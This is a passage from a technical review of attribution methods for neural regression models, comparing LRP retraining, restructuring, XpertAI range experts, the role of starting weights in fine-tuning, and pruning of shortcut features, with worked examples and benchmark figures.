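Shifting was far worse. On the max dataset, its error rose from 1.03 at q = 0.25 to 4.94 at q = 0.5 and 22.99 at q = 0.75. Shifting subtracts an equal share of ỹ from every feature's attribution, even if the feature contributed nothing. As ỹ approaches the prediction, the total to divide among the features shrinks while these subtractions grow. In the auction, shifting changes the attributions from 681 and 419 to 181 and −81, and its squared error is more than four times that of scaling.

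For one Friedman example, Letzgus and colleagues plot the attributions at each reference value ỹ. Scaling changes the size of the scores but keeps their proportions. With retraining, the proportions also change as ỹ rises and follow the Shapley values more closely, especially for the most important features.

### Errors that come from LRP itself

Part of the remaining error comes from LRP itself, which can differ from Shapley values for any network. In the auction, LRP gives bidder 1 about 31 too much both in the original network (681 instead of 650) and in the network with the lowered hidden bias (131 instead of 100), so changing the reference value adds no error in that case. The benchmark does not include LRP's error on the original function, so we cannot tell how much of the error there comes from LRP and how much from retraining.

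Higgs and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about comparing LRP scores with Shapley values. They built one physical reference for methods with a baseline chosen by the user, such as Shapley values, and another for methods with an implicit baseline, such as LRP. Except for one LRP rule, the sizes of the attributions had correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference, but only 0.19 to 0.33 with the other. An LRP score can therefore be far from a Shapley value because the two are measured from different baselines. This is probably a smaller problem in the benchmark of Letzgus and colleagues, where the features have a mean of zero and both methods can use the average input as their baseline.

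Higgs and colleagues also warn that LRP rules that amplify positive contributions can distort the balance between opposing effects in regression. LRP-γ is one of these rules, but it helps in the auction. With γ = 0, the attributions for the original network would be 1100 and 0, much further from the Shapley values of 650 and 450. The benefit of retraining might therefore differ with another value of γ, but the benchmark tests only one.

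Letzgus and colleagues compare only the retrained network's LRP scores with the Shapley reference, which does not separate errors in the explanation from differences between the retrained network and the original. Shapley values depend only on the function, so one could separate the two by computing them for both networks, clipped in the same way. If the values matched, any remaining error would come from LRP; otherwise, the retrained network would be using the features differently from the original.

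The benchmark also covers only networks whose Shapley values can be computed, and these don't need retraining because the Shapley values can be used directly. The method is meant for larger networks, where it can't be checked against Shapley values. Letzgus and colleagues considered retraining too slow for their network that estimates age from photographs, but used it on a model of molecular energies.

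### The band and the starting weights

Every retrained network in the benchmark used the same band and started from the original weights. Letzgus and colleagues do not report results for networks retrained on every example, with a different band, or from random weights. They also do not say which remedy, if any, they used against the bias-only solution in these runs. Their results therefore show that the whole procedure produced the 17 per cent reduction, but not how much the band or the starting weights contributed.

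Training a copy from random starting weights would be an especially useful comparison. The copy would have no original solution to shift, so it would have to learn a new internal representation even with a free output bias. It might also be more likely to use different features from the original network.

The published code does not include these comparisons. The repository's Ecosyste.ms entry, *Toward Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Regression Models*, lists functions for restructuring a network but none for retraining one.

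## Tests of two alternatives to full retraining

Retraining produces a network that suits LRP with the new reference value, but that network may use different features from the original. Two other methods limit this risk. Restructuring calculates new top layers that keep the network's function the same. XpertAI trains several new sets of top layers, each for a different range of outputs, and includes a training step to keep them dependent on the same features as the original.

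### Restructuring and flooding

Letzgus and colleagues designed restructuring for networks that end in a ReLU layer followed by a linear output, y = Σⱼ aⱼwⱼ + b, where aⱼ is the activation of hidden unit j. Instead of lowering the bias b by ỹ, restructuring subtracts a reference activation ãⱼ from each hidden unit:

y − ỹ = Σⱼ (aⱼ − ãⱼ) wⱼ + b

This holds for any reference activations with Σⱼ ãⱼwⱼ = ỹ. Many sets of values meet this condition, and they lead to different explanations. Letzgus and colleagues choose among them with a rule they call flooding, which lowers every activation by the same amount t but never below zero:

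ãⱼ = max(0, aⱼ − t)

A search finds the t that gives the right ỹ. Each unit then keeps only aⱼ − ãⱼ, which is at most t. The rule assumes that large activations represent coarse effects, such as the general price level, and small ones represent fine differences.

In the auction network, the hidden activations are 2000 for the sum of the bids (the coarse unit), 200 for their difference (the fine unit) and 0, each with an output weight of ½. For ỹ = 1000, the reference activations must add up to 2000, and t = 100 gives 1900, 100 and 0. The coarse and fine units now contribute 50 each, instead of 1000 and 100.

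The table compares flooding with other choices under the same LRP settings as before. The Shapley values for the gain over 1000 are 100 and 0.

| Reference activations | Coarse unit | Fine unit | Bidder 1 | Bidder 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 (original network) | 1000 | 100 | 681 | 419 |
| 1818, 182, 0 (proportional) | 91 | 9 | 62 | 38 |
| 1900, 100, 0 (flooding) | 50 | 50 | 93 | 7 |
| 2000, 0, 0 (coarse unit only) | 0 | 100 | 131 | −31 |

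Proportional reference activations give the same attributions as rescaling the original scores. Assigning the whole reference to the coarse unit overcorrects. Flooding gives attributions between these two, and its squared error is 96 per cent lower than rescaling's.

### Three ReLUs in place of one

LRP cannot directly explain a hidden unit that outputs max(0, z) − ã, where z is its incoming sum. Restructuring therefore replaces it with three ordinary ReLUs:

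max(0, z) − ã = max(0, z − ã) + max(0, −z) − max(0, ã − z)

The identity holds for every z as long as ã is not negative. For the coarse unit, with z = 2000 and ã = 1900, the three terms are 100, 0 and 0. If the bids change to 300 and 200, z is 500 and the terms are 0, 0 and −1400, so the unit contributes −700. The other units contribute nothing, so the network correctly outputs −700. The network with the lowered hidden bias gave 50 for the same bids.

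A restructured network outputs exactly f(x) − ỹ for every input, while a retrained one only approximates this, and only inside the output band. Restructuring cannot introduce or hide a shortcut, because it changes the function only by subtracting the constant ỹ.

The reference activations depend on the example, so each example needs its own restructured network. Building one requires searching for a single number, but no training, and Letzgus and colleagues report that the method runs as quickly as ordinary LRP. Restructuring triples the size of the last hidden layer.

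The main limitation is that the network must end in a ReLU layer followed by a linear layer. Many image networks qualify because the linear layer can include average pooling. The reference activations depend on the output neuron's weights, so a network with several outputs must be restructured separately for each one.

### Restructuring on the benchmark

In the comparison with Shapley values, restructuring had an error more than 22 per cent lower than rescaled LRP scores did, compared with 17 per cent for retraining. The reduction ranged from about 15 per cent on the max dataset to 34 per cent on Friedman. It was about 17 per cent for the lowest reference value and more than 25 per cent for the middle one.

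Most of restructuring's lead over retraining in these averages comes from the Boston data, where retraining barely helped. On the other four datasets, restructuring reduced the error by an average of 21 per cent and retraining by 20 per cent. Across all five, restructuring had the lower error in 9 of the 15 combinations of dataset and reference value. The benchmark is therefore stronger evidence that restructuring can match retraining without any training than that it is more accurate.

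Flooding works well only if the network represents coarse effects in a few strongly active units. Letzgus and colleagues found that flooding's advantage over rescaling was larger in networks with 20 hidden units than in networks with 256. Their explanation is that a large network can spread one coarse effect over many units, and flooding then wrongly treats the small activations as fine effects.

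Suppose 20 identical units, each with an activation of 100, replace the coarse unit in the auction network. The network still computes the same price, and ordinary LRP still gives 681 and 419. But flooding now lowers each activation by only 9.5, so the fine unit contributes 5 of the 100 to be explained. The attributions become 59 and 41, slightly worse than the 62 and 38 from rescaling, so an exact output does not guarantee a good explanation.

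### Estimating age from faces

Letzgus and colleagues also restructured their age-estimation network, which is too large for exact Shapley values. It consists of a pretrained image network followed by 256 ReLU units and a linear output, and they had trained it on about 20,000 photographs. They explained its predictions for a baby, a 50-year-old and a 96-year-old relative to ages 10, 40 and 80.

When the prediction is below the reference value, flooding has to find activations that produce a higher output than the actual ones. Raising all activations equally may not do this, because it changes the output in proportion to the sum of the weights, which can be zero or negative. For these cases, Letzgus and colleagues lower the units with negative weights by t and raise those with positive weights by t/4, both of which increase the output.

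The whole face of the 96-year-old contributed to the high prediction relative to age 10, but the positive scores were mainly around the eyes relative to age 80. The 50-year-old's face had no strong scores relative to age 40, which Letzgus and colleagues interpret to mean that it had no features unusual for that age. For the baby, the eyes were most important relative to age 10, but the area around the hairline and hat became more important as the reference age rose. The network may have treated the hat as white hair.

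These examples are plausible, but they are only three photographs, and Letzgus and colleagues did not test whether the highlighted areas affect the output. The heat maps also depend on the choice of LRP rule, not only on ỹ. According to Higgs and colleagues, each rule implicitly sets a reference for every neuron. The α1β0 rule, used in the convolutional layers, keeps inhibitory inputs at their actual values in that reference, so they receive no attribution. Restructuring changes the reference only in the top layers.

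Higgs and colleagues compared LRP rules in tests on Lorenz-63. Scores from the α1β0 rule correlated at 0.68 with the product of input and gradient, while scores from two other LRP rules correlated at 0.95. A different rule could therefore have produced noticeably different faces with the same reference age.

### XpertAI's range experts

In *XpertAI*, revised in 2025, Letzgus and colleagues divide the output scale into ranges of width τ and assign each range to a "range expert". Expert m, counting from zero, outputs the part of the prediction that lies in its range:

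zₘ = min(max(y − mτ, 0), τ)

With τ = 500, an auction price of 1100 becomes 500, 500 and 100. If the outputs are never negative, the experts' values add up to the original prediction. A user who wants to know why the price is above 1000 explains only the third value, and one who wants to know why it is above 500 explains the sum of the last two. More generally, a query is a weighted sum of the experts. Its attributions add up to its value if each expert's attributions satisfy conservation.

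One of their examples uses about 1,700 Spanish red wines rated by thousands of testers. According to integrated gradients, price was by far the most important feature in the network's predictions of excellent ratings. When the experts instead compared the excellent wines with good ones, the contribution of price almost vanished, and the other features together mattered much more. The choice of comparison affects what a buyer might conclude. However, the network explained only about 70 per cent of the variance in ratings.

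For the auction, the third expert computes the clipped function g⁺ as long as the price is at most 1500. This is enough for Shapley values and integrated gradients but not for LRP, because every expert receives only the predicted price as input. Passing relevance back through the price would give each expert's attributions the original proportions, as in rescaling.

For LRP, XpertAI therefore trains a surrogate with one output per expert. The surrogate takes hidden activations as its input, so the information does not have to pass through the predicted price. Its loss requires the right value inside a range but only the right side outside it. For the auction, these outputs incur no loss:

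| Price | Expert for 0–500 | Expert for 500–1000 | Expert for 1000–1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 | 0 or less | 0 or less |
| 700 | 500 or more | 200 | 0 or less |
| 1100 | 500 or more | 500 or more | 100 |

Clipping each output to the interval from 0 to 500 then gives values that add up to the price.

### Keeping the original features

XpertAI randomly switches off hidden activations during training, with a chosen probability, so that the surrogate keeps using the same features as the original network. Suppose the hidden activations are readings from two identical thermometers and the original network uses only the first. When the first reading is switched off, the original outputs 0, but a surrogate that uses the second reading still outputs 3. The loss penalises this difference, which would never appear on the ordinary training data because the two readings always match there.

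This also connects the training step to Shapley values, which are calculated by comparing outputs with different sets of inputs switched off. If the surrogate matched the original for every such set, the two would have the same Shapley values for these activations. The argument does not fully extend to pixels. Removing a pixel may change many activations without switching any of them off, and training does not include those combinations of changed activations.

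Letzgus and colleagues recommend the simplest expert that can learn its range. A linear expert without a bias term was enough for some of their small datasets. For harder tasks, they copied the top layers and adjusted them with a low learning rate, which keeps the solution close to the original. In the digit task below, they froze the convolutional layers and retrained only the fully connected ones.

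### Tests of faithfulness

Letzgus and colleagues tested the explanations by replacing an example's features one by one, in order of attribution, with those of a real example whose output was at the reference value. They recorded the original network's output after each replacement. A random order would produce roughly a straight line from the first output to the last, so the score is the area between the recorded curve and that line. They did this from the highest attribution down and from the lowest up, and added the two areas.

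The table gives the improvement in this score from using three experts. For LRP, the ranges are standard deviations over five retraining runs.

| Dataset | LRP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | +50.7% ± 3.5 | +7.2% |
| Wine | +19.8% ± 1.2 | +10.6% |
| Friedman | +12.6% ± 0.4 | +1.9% |
| California housing | +2.5% ± 0.9 | +9.7% |
| Diabetes | +3.8% ± 1.6 | +4.4% |

The largest gain came on a task built to have different patterns in different ranges of the target. The inputs are images of the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 6, and the target is a number from 0 to 1. Each digit has its own third of that range, and within that third the target depends on the digit's rotation. Heat maps from the experts showed the effect of rotation, which ordinary LRP obscured. The gain was small on California housing, which has no such built-in division.

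The scores are for the original network's output, so a surrogate that relied on different features would tend to do badly, which makes the consistent gains reassuring. The score depends only on the order of the features, and rescaling does not change that order, so the experts also improve on rescaled LRP scores. But the percentages are not comparable with the 17 and 22 per cent reductions on the earlier benchmark, because that benchmark also measured the size of each attribution.

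Using more experts improved LRP's score on the digits. In a second test, where both examples in each comparison fell in the same range, three experts raised the score from 0.40 to 0.56, and nine raised it from 0.49 to 0.78. Integrated gradients scored 0.93 and 1.32 in the same comparisons without any experts. On this task, switching to integrated gradients improved the score more than training experts for LRP.

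For the faces, XpertAI showed an effect that ordinary LRP had not. Letzgus and colleagues examined people whom the network predicted to be older than 77. The average explanation relative to 77 had positive scores around the eyes but negative scores around the mouth, especially the lips and teeth. The researchers then replaced each area with the same part of the average face in the dataset. Replacing the eyes consistently lowered the predicted age, while replacing the mouth raised it in many cases. The average face comes from people of all ages, so the result supports the negative scores for the mouth but does not establish that the effect is specific to ages above 77.

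### A wind turbine with known losses

Real data rarely come with correct attributions, so Letzgus and colleagues added a known effect to measurements from a 2-megawatt wind turbine. A turbine loses power if it does not face directly into the wind. They added random misalignments of up to 15 degrees to the data. Below the wind speed at which the turbine reaches full power, they multiplied its output by the cube of the cosine of the misalignment angle, which removes about 10 per cent of the power at 15 degrees.

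They trained a small network on the altered data and compared its attributions for misalignment with the losses they had introduced. Ordinary LRP systematically overestimated the losses because it included effects from outside the turbine's current operating range. Using experts for different operating ranges brought the attributions much closer to the true losses on average. Unlike the replacement test, this test checks the size of an attribution in kilowatts, but it covers only one feature, whose effect follows a simple formula.

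An earlier experiment got accurate attributions without changing the network. In *An XAI framework for robust and transparent data-driven wind turbine power curve models* (2023), Letzgus and Müller computed Shapley values for a similar network from three different baseline inputs. The attributions did not match the losses when the baseline set all inputs to zero or to their averages over the training data. The best baseline used zero misalignment and the average air density and turbulence at the current wind speed. When a network has only a few inputs, a well-chosen baseline can make experts unnecessary, but users must know what normal operation looks like for each input.

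A suitable baseline can also reveal effects that offset each other. In one February measurement, the turbine produced about 40 kilowatts more than expected for the wind speed because favourable weather more than made up for the loss from significant misalignment. In September it produced about 100 kilowatts less than expected, but the attributions pointed to the weather rather than a technical fault.

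### Exactness, cost and risk

The three approaches differ most in how they preserve the original function when the attribution method is LRP:

| | Full retraining | Restructuring | XpertAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match to the original output | Approximate, inside the band | Exact for every input | Approximate, within each range |
| Cost of a new reference value | Another training run | A short search per example | None at a range boundary |
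| Risk of using different features | Present | None | Reduced by switching off activations |

XpertAI is attractive if users ask many questions about the same network, because one round of training covers all the ranges and the experts' stored explanations can be added together to answer a new query. But weighting the experts does not move the boundaries of their ranges. With τ = 500, the available reference values are 0, 500, 1000 and so on, and a question about 1200 requires new experts. Narrower ranges provide more reference values but leave fewer training examples in each range.

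Letzgus and colleagues recommend restructuring whenever the top layers allow it, and retraining if they do not or if users want to avoid altering the network's internals. The auction with 20 coarse units is a reason to check restructured explanations too, for example by replacing features and measuring the change in output. In *XpertAI*, Letzgus and colleagues also suggest explaining the top layers by switching off activations and using LRP only for the layers below. This could remove the need for the surrogate, and with it the risk that the explained network uses different features from the original.

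## What the starting weights and the order of training contribute

Letzgus and colleagues retrained networks from their original weights and did not compare this with other starting points. One alternative is to start with random weights in a network of the same design and train it on the original network's outputs. Starting from the original weights usually shortens training and keeps the new network closer to the one users want explained. But it can also preserve a shortcut that the retraining was meant to remove.

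### How the starting weights leave a trace

Suppose the original model for the two thermometers that always agree, x₁ and x₂, is f = x₁, with weights (1, 0). A copy that starts from these weights already gives the right outputs, so training does not change it. A second copy starts from the random weights (−0.5, 0.3). Because the two readings are equal, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount and stops at (0.1, 0.9), where they add up to 1. Both copies then reproduce every output of the original, but their attributions differ. At the input (3, 3), they are 3 and 0 for the first copy and 0.3 and 2.7 for the second.

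An explanation target can remove this difference. If the target for x₂ is a gradient of zero, both copies end at (1, 0). The starting weights matter only in directions that neither the outputs nor the target determines. A map with a value for every pixel leaves fewer of these directions than a permitted region does. A reference value leaves the most, because it only changes the outputs that the network has to learn.

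Shortcuts can survive for the same reason. Suppose the original model has a large weight for a copyright tag, but no image in the retraining data has a tag. The tag's input is always zero, so the derivative of the prediction loss with respect to that weight is zero, and training does not change it. A network with random starting weights would not learn to use the tag from these images.

Most evidence on starting weights comes from ordinary fine-tuning, which adapts a pretrained network to a new task without an explanation target. The clearest benefit of pretrained weights is faster training. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (2018), object detectors with random starting weights caught up with pretrained ones but needed about 72 passes through the data instead of 24. *Why pre-training is beneficial for downstream classification tasks?* (2024) found that networks trained from scratch learned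 many patterns that they later discarded, while pretrained networks learned the useful ones more directly, which may explain the difference in speed.

Some benefits disappear if training continues too long. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) found that pretrained image classifiers were unusually robust to unfamiliar data during fine-tuning but lost this advantage as they converged, while randomly initialised classifiers never had it.

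### Three ways to stay close to the original

Starting from the original weights θ₀ does not guarantee that the network stays near them. One remedy is a penalty on the distance travelled:

minimise L(θ) + (α/2) · ‖θ − θ₀‖²

Here L is the training loss, including any explanation loss, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With θ₀ = 0, the penalty becomes ordinary weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero.

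Freezing layers is stricter. If θ_A contains the weights of the frozen layers and θ_B the rest, training solves

minimise L(θ_A, θ_B) over θ_B, with θ_A = θ_A,₀

This is the same as an infinitely strong distance penalty on θ_A and none on θ_B.

The third option penalises changes in the outputs and lets the weights move:

minimise L(θ) + (μ/N) · Σₙ (f(xₙ; θ) − f(xₙ; θ₀))²

These restrictions have different effects on attributions. In the thermometer example, moving from (1, 0) to (0, 1) changes no outputs, so the output penalty is 0, but the weight penalty with α = 1 is 1. An output penalty therefore suits a user who wants new attributions for the same predictions, while a weight penalty suits one who wants to keep the features the original model relied on.

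Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, calculate how far a network can move under the weight penalty. For a squared prediction error and a constant α, the distance after training time t is at most

2Kr · (1 − e^(−αt)) / α

where K limits how quickly the outputs change with the weights, and r is the size of the initial error over all training examples. Without the penalty, the bound is 2Krt and keeps growing. With α = 0.1 it never exceeds 20Kr, so at t = 100 it is a tenth of the bound without the penalty. The theorem doesn't cover an explanation loss, but it does apply to retraining for a reference value. There the initial error is ỹ on every example, so doubling ỹ doubles the bound.

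Rahimi Afzal and colleagues warn that a stronger penalty can confine the network to such a small neighbourhood that it learns the new task poorly. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) proves a similar trade-off for a linear model, where a stronger pull towards the starting weights helps protect the old task but raises the loss on the new one.

Another drawback of the weight penalty is that, for a new reference value, it favours the bias-only solution. In the auction network, lowering the output bias by 1000 adds 1000² to the squared distance and leaves the proportions of the attributions unchanged. Lowering the first hidden unit's bias by 2000 improves the attributions but adds four times as much. The penalty is therefore best used with the output bias frozen as well.

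### When training keeps pretrained features

*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) studies when a network reuses its old features and when it learns new ones. It analyzes a diagonal linear network, in which each feature's coefficient is the difference between two products, each multiplying a first-layer weight by a second-layer weight. Taking a difference allows the coefficient to be negative. The network can represent only linear functions, but it learns differently from ordinary linear regression because training changes both layers.

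Many sets of coefficients can fit a small dataset perfectly. Anguita and colleagues prove that fine-tuning chooses the set with the smallest total penalty, where a coefficient z contributes

q(z) = (s/4) · (1 − √(1 + u²) + u · arsinh(u)), with u = 2z/s

The quantity s depends on the feature's pretrained coefficient β and on the weights before pretraining:

s = 2c(1 + r)(1 + √(1 + (β/c)²)) + γ²

Here c is the overall size of the initial weights. The relative scale r runs from −1 to 1 and is negative if the second layer starts with larger weights than the first. The second layer gets new weights of size γ before fine-tuning. A larger s lowers the penalty on a coefficient. Because s grows with the size of β, fine-tuning favors features the network already uses.

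The table applies the formula to a coefficient of 1 with γ = 0. It compares a feature whose coefficient was 1 after pretraining with one whose coefficient was 0.

| Weights before pretraining | Penalty, old feature | Penalty, new feature | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and balanced (c = 0.001, r = 0) | 0.23 | 2.95 | 13 |
| Small, larger in the second layer (c = 0.001, r = −0.9) | 1.05 | 4.11 | 4 |
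| Large and balanced (c = 10, r = 0) | 0.012 | 0.012 | 1 |

When the starting weights are small and balanced, the penalty for using a new feature is 13 times the penalty for using one learned in pretraining. The two penalties are equal when the starting weights are large, so pretraining then has almost no influence on which features the network uses later.

Anguita and colleagues distinguish four regimes. A network may reuse old features with little adaptation, ignore them and learn a few new ones, do neither (as in the last row of the table), or partly reuse and partly refine its features. They also prove that a network cannot have both the strongest preference for old features and the strongest preference for using few features.

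They tested the theory on an 18-layer image classifier, which they pretrained on 98 classes of small photographs and fine-tuned on the other two. They repeated this with 50 random choices of classes. As predicted, smaller initial weights in the early layers improved accuracy on new images, and larger weights throughout the network reduced it. The intermediate settings did not always rank in a consistent order.

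One assumption limits what this means for retraining. Anguita and colleagues reset the network's output to zero before fine-tuning, whereas retraining for an explanation target normally starts from the original outputs. Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, keep the original function. In their analysis, when the two layers start with nearly equal weights, the penalty on a coefficient z is approximately

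- |z| if the original model did not use the feature,
- 0 if the original model used it with the same sign,
- 2|z| if the original model used it with the opposite sign.

The size of the original coefficient hardly matters. If the labels contain no noise, the number of examples needed to find the correct coefficients is at most proportional to

s* + f₀ + m · ln d

apart from a small term for the confidence level. Here d is the number of available features, s* the number that are relevant, f₀ the number of irrelevant features that the original model used, and m the number of relevant features that it missed or used with the wrong sign. Suppose 50 of 10,000 features are relevant. Without a useful starting point, the expression is about 510. If the original model has 45 of the 50 right and uses no irrelevant ones, it falls to 96.

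Irrelevant features that the original model used are a problem because there is no penalty for keeping them. If the labels are noiseless, enough data removes these features. With noisy labels and early stopping, Declèves and colleagues can guarantee only that training adds no new irrelevant features, and more data does not generally ensure that the old ones disappear. An explicit penalty on all coefficients does remove them under suitable conditions, even if the penalty is weak on the inherited features.

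This suggests using the starting weights to preserve what the original model has learned, and an explanation loss to add the missing penalty on features that people know to be wrong. But the theory does not prove that this works for real shortcuts, because it assumes that the features are independent, while a shortcut typically appears together with the features that should determine the label.

### A good start or a short journey

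Fine-tuned networks may do well because they start from good weights or because training changes those weights little. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these effects in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, a study of texture recognition. Their network starts from weights that implement the scattering transform, rather than from pretrained weights. This existing algorithm describes an image by passing it through wavelets, filters that respond to detail of a particular size and direction.

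Zhang and colleagues first froze the filters and trained only the final classifier, then trained the whole network with a penalty on the distance between the filters and their starting values. For comparison, they trained a network of the same design from random weights. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for three of their four datasets, averaged over at least three runs. DTD contains photographs of textures, EuroSAT contains satellite images, and MINC-2500 contains photographs of materials.

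| Dataset and share of training data | Random start | Frozen wavelets | Wavelet start, no penalty | Wavelet start, penalty weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTD, 10% | 11.1 | 17.2 | 19.3 | 19.1 |
| DTD, 100% | 34.1 | 35.4 | 43.3 | 40.8 |
| EuroSAT, 0.5% | 45.4 | 27.8 | 64.8 | 62.8 |
| EuroSAT, 100% | 92.0 | 87.1 | 94.5 | 92.0 |
| MINC-2500, 0.2% | 11.9 | 9.0 | 15.6 | 15.5 |
| MINC-2500, 100% | 55.4 | 40.6 | 57.2 | 50.0 |

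Starting from wavelets helped in every row. On EuroSAT, the advantage over random weights was 19 percentage points with very little data and 2.5 points with all of it. On DTD, it stayed at about 9 points. Freezing the filters was much less reliable, since the frozen network did worse than the randomly initialised one in four of the six rows.

Limiting the movement did not clearly improve accuracy in any of these experiments. It did narrow the gap between training and test accuracy, from 20 points to 3 on the full MINC-2500 data. But test accuracy also fell, from 57 to 50 per cent, so the gap narrowed because the network fitted its training data less well.

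Zhang and colleagues also started from random weights and penalised their distance from the wavelet filters. This improved accuracy over the network without a penalty and avoided the collapse to 2.5 per cent accuracy that strong weight decay caused on the full DTD data. Penalising distance from good weights can therefore help even when training starts elsewhere. On two datasets, though, this network had a larger gap between training and test accuracy than the one that started from the wavelets, probably because its weights had to change more.

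The comparison between random and wavelet starts does not fully isolate the effect of the starting weights, because the two networks also differed in the order of training. All the weights in the randomly initialised network were trained in a single phase.

None of these networks was trained to match an explanation target. The results still suggest that the original weights should help most when there are few training examples, which is common when people have to mark the relevant regions by hand. They also suggest trying a weak penalty on distance from those weights, or none, before a strong one. But the wavelets were chosen because they suit textures, whereas a model that needs correcting may rely on a shortcut, so staying close to its weights could do harm.

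Zhang and colleagues also found that the retrained filters still resembled wavelets, even compared with randomly initialised filters whose weights had changed by the same amount. This matters for LRP because its scores depend on the weights.

### Alternating between labels and explanations

The order of training can also change how a network balances accuracy against explanation fit. *Machine Learning from Explanations* argues that when both losses enter one sum, their gradients can point in opposite directions and leave the network stuck. Its method alternates between two stages instead:

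1. Update the whole network to reduce the prediction loss.
2. Cover everything outside the marked region of each image, and adjust one layer so that the features of the full image resemble those of the covered one.

With f for the layers that extract features, m for an added mapping layer and e(x) for the mask, the loss in the second stage is

KL(softmax(f(x · e(x))) ‖ softmax(m(f(x))))

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. This stage changes only m. The target is a pattern of internal features and not an attribution, so no attribution method is involved.

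The paper compares the full method with two variants, one without the mapping layer and one that keeps it but trains on both losses together. The three tasks are to distinguish simple drawings of foxes from those of cats, upward triangles from downward ones, and one bird species from a similar one. The table gives final test accuracy in per cent.

| Task and number of images | Full method | No mapping layer | Both losses together |
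|---|---|---|---|
| Foxes and cats, 100 | 79.9 | 73.3 | 78.8 |
| Foxes and cats, 500 | 87.4 | 80.3 | 79.6 |
| Triangles, 100 | 87.4 | 80.1 | 87.1 |
| Birds, 30 | 77.7 | 52.2 | 54.5 |
| Birds, 60 | 86.0 | 78.3 | 77.2 |

Alternation made a large difference on the birds and on 500 foxes and cats, but almost none in the other two rows. The mapping layer mattered in all five rows, although the version without it did slightly better with 1,000 foxes and cats (90.9 against 90.3 per cent).

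Conflicting gradients probably do not explain the whole benefit of alternation. Two small steps of ordinary gradient descent, one per loss, nearly match one step on the weighted sum. If the learning rates are η₁ for the labels and η₂ for the explanations, the equivalent weight is λ = η₂/η₁. Alternation can still differ if the steps are large, or if each stage has its own optimiser that rescales its steps, as in the experiments with drawings. Joint training with a better λ might therefore achieve part of the same benefit.

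The full two-stage method also did better than the input-gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues. After training on 50 triangles, networks had to judge the direction of pentagons cut from the middle of triangles. Networks trained with the two-stage method were right for 83 per cent of the pentagons, compared with 71 per cent for training on labels alone and 60 per cent for the gradient penalty. This is good evidence that the networks had learned the intended rule, because the test does not rely on heat maps. The networks had only two or three convolutional layers, so the results may not carry over to retraining a large original model.

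### Trimming what verified explanations do not use

A user may receive a trained network whose explanations all look right, because the available data happen not to contain its shortcut. There is then no wrong attribution to penalise. Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, use the original attributions on these verified examples as the explanation target and weaken everything else. Their objective is

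minimise E[‖R(x, θ) − R(x, θ₀)‖² + Ω(x, θ)]

where R is the vector of attributions and Ω measures how strongly the network responds to changes in its input, including changes that never occur in the available data. Solving this directly would be very slow. Linhardt and colleagues therefore apply it to the connections in one layer at a time, for attribution methods such as LRP and integrated gradients. With a simplifying assumption, the solution is a formula that needs no gradient descent:

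new weight = old weight · E[aᵢ²] / (E[aᵢ²] + λ)

Here aᵢ is the activation of the neuron where the connection starts, and λ sets the strength of the trimming. Suppose one neuron detects horses and has a mean squared activation of 4 on the verified images, while another detects copyright tags and never becomes active on them. With λ = 1, the horse neuron's connections keep 80 per cent of their strength and the tag neuron's connections drop to zero.

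If one neuron responds to both horses and tags, this rule cannot separate them. A second version therefore trims combinations of neurons. It finds these combinations by principal component analysis, which identifies the main patterns in which activations vary together.

Linhardt and colleagues tested the second version on a language model that classified film reviews. They had added the sentence "But that's just my unrefined opinion" to a quarter of the positive reviews in the training data. They trimmed the model using 2,000 reviews without the sentence, which lowered its accuracy on ordinary reviews from 92.4 to 90.1 per cent. When every test review contained the added sentence, the original model scored 50 per cent, no better than guessing, and the trimmed model scored 88.8 per cent.

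No method completely removed the shortcut on photographs of skin lesions, some of which showed coloured patches. Only trimming combinations of neurons raised accuracy on images with an added patch by more than 10 percentage points. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean images improved accuracy on clean images but barely changed it on images with the patch. As with the weight for the copyright tag, leaving the shortcut out of the new data was not enough to remove it from the model.

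The experiments also included a method that preserves the original outputs while shrinking the weights. It was less effective on some datasets, but it could change only the last layer, whereas trimming affected many. The comparison therefore does not show that preserving attributions is better than preserving outputs.

Trimming can only weaken what the network has already learned, so it cannot introduce a new shortcut, but it can remove useful features that are missing from the verified examples. In a test on recognising blond hair, trimming improved detection for groups that the original model often missed, such as men and people wearing neckties, but worsened it for people with hats and for blurred photographs. In a task with mountain bikes, no method improved on the original model when the shortcut was present. Linhardt and colleagues chose the strongest trimming that kept accuracy on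 clean validation data within 5 per cent of the original, which is effectively a loss tolerance. They recommend 1 to 5 per cent as a rule of thumb.

### The missing comparison

There appears to be no published experiment that trains the same network with the same explanation loss both from its original weights and from random weights. Small regression networks would be enough for a first test, because their Shapley values are practical to compute. One feature should be a planted shortcut, so that the experiment tests both whether good features are preserved and whether bad ones survive.

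The experiment needs three starting points: the original weights, random weights, and the original weights shuffled within each layer. Shuffling destroys the learned features but keeps the sizes of the weights, which also matter, according to Anguita and colleagues. Each start should be run with and without a penalty on the distance from the original weights, and with different numbers of annotated examples. All networks should learn the original model's outputs and train until they reach the same error on separate data. Stopping after a fixed number of steps would favour the original weights, because random ones need longer.

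The researchers should measure how well each network's explanations fit the target on new examples, how closely its Shapley values match those of the original network, and how its output changes when they remove the shortcut. If the original weights help mainly because of their learned features, they should do better than both random and shuffled weights. If the sizes of the weights matter most, shuffled weights should do about as well as the originals. If random weights with a distance penalty do as well as the original weights, the pull towards the original matters more than the starting point. The planted shortcut could reverse the ranking. If the shortcut is absent from the target, the retraining data and the original network's outputs on that data, the network that starts from random weights may depend on it least.

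## Controlled experiments with planted shortcuts

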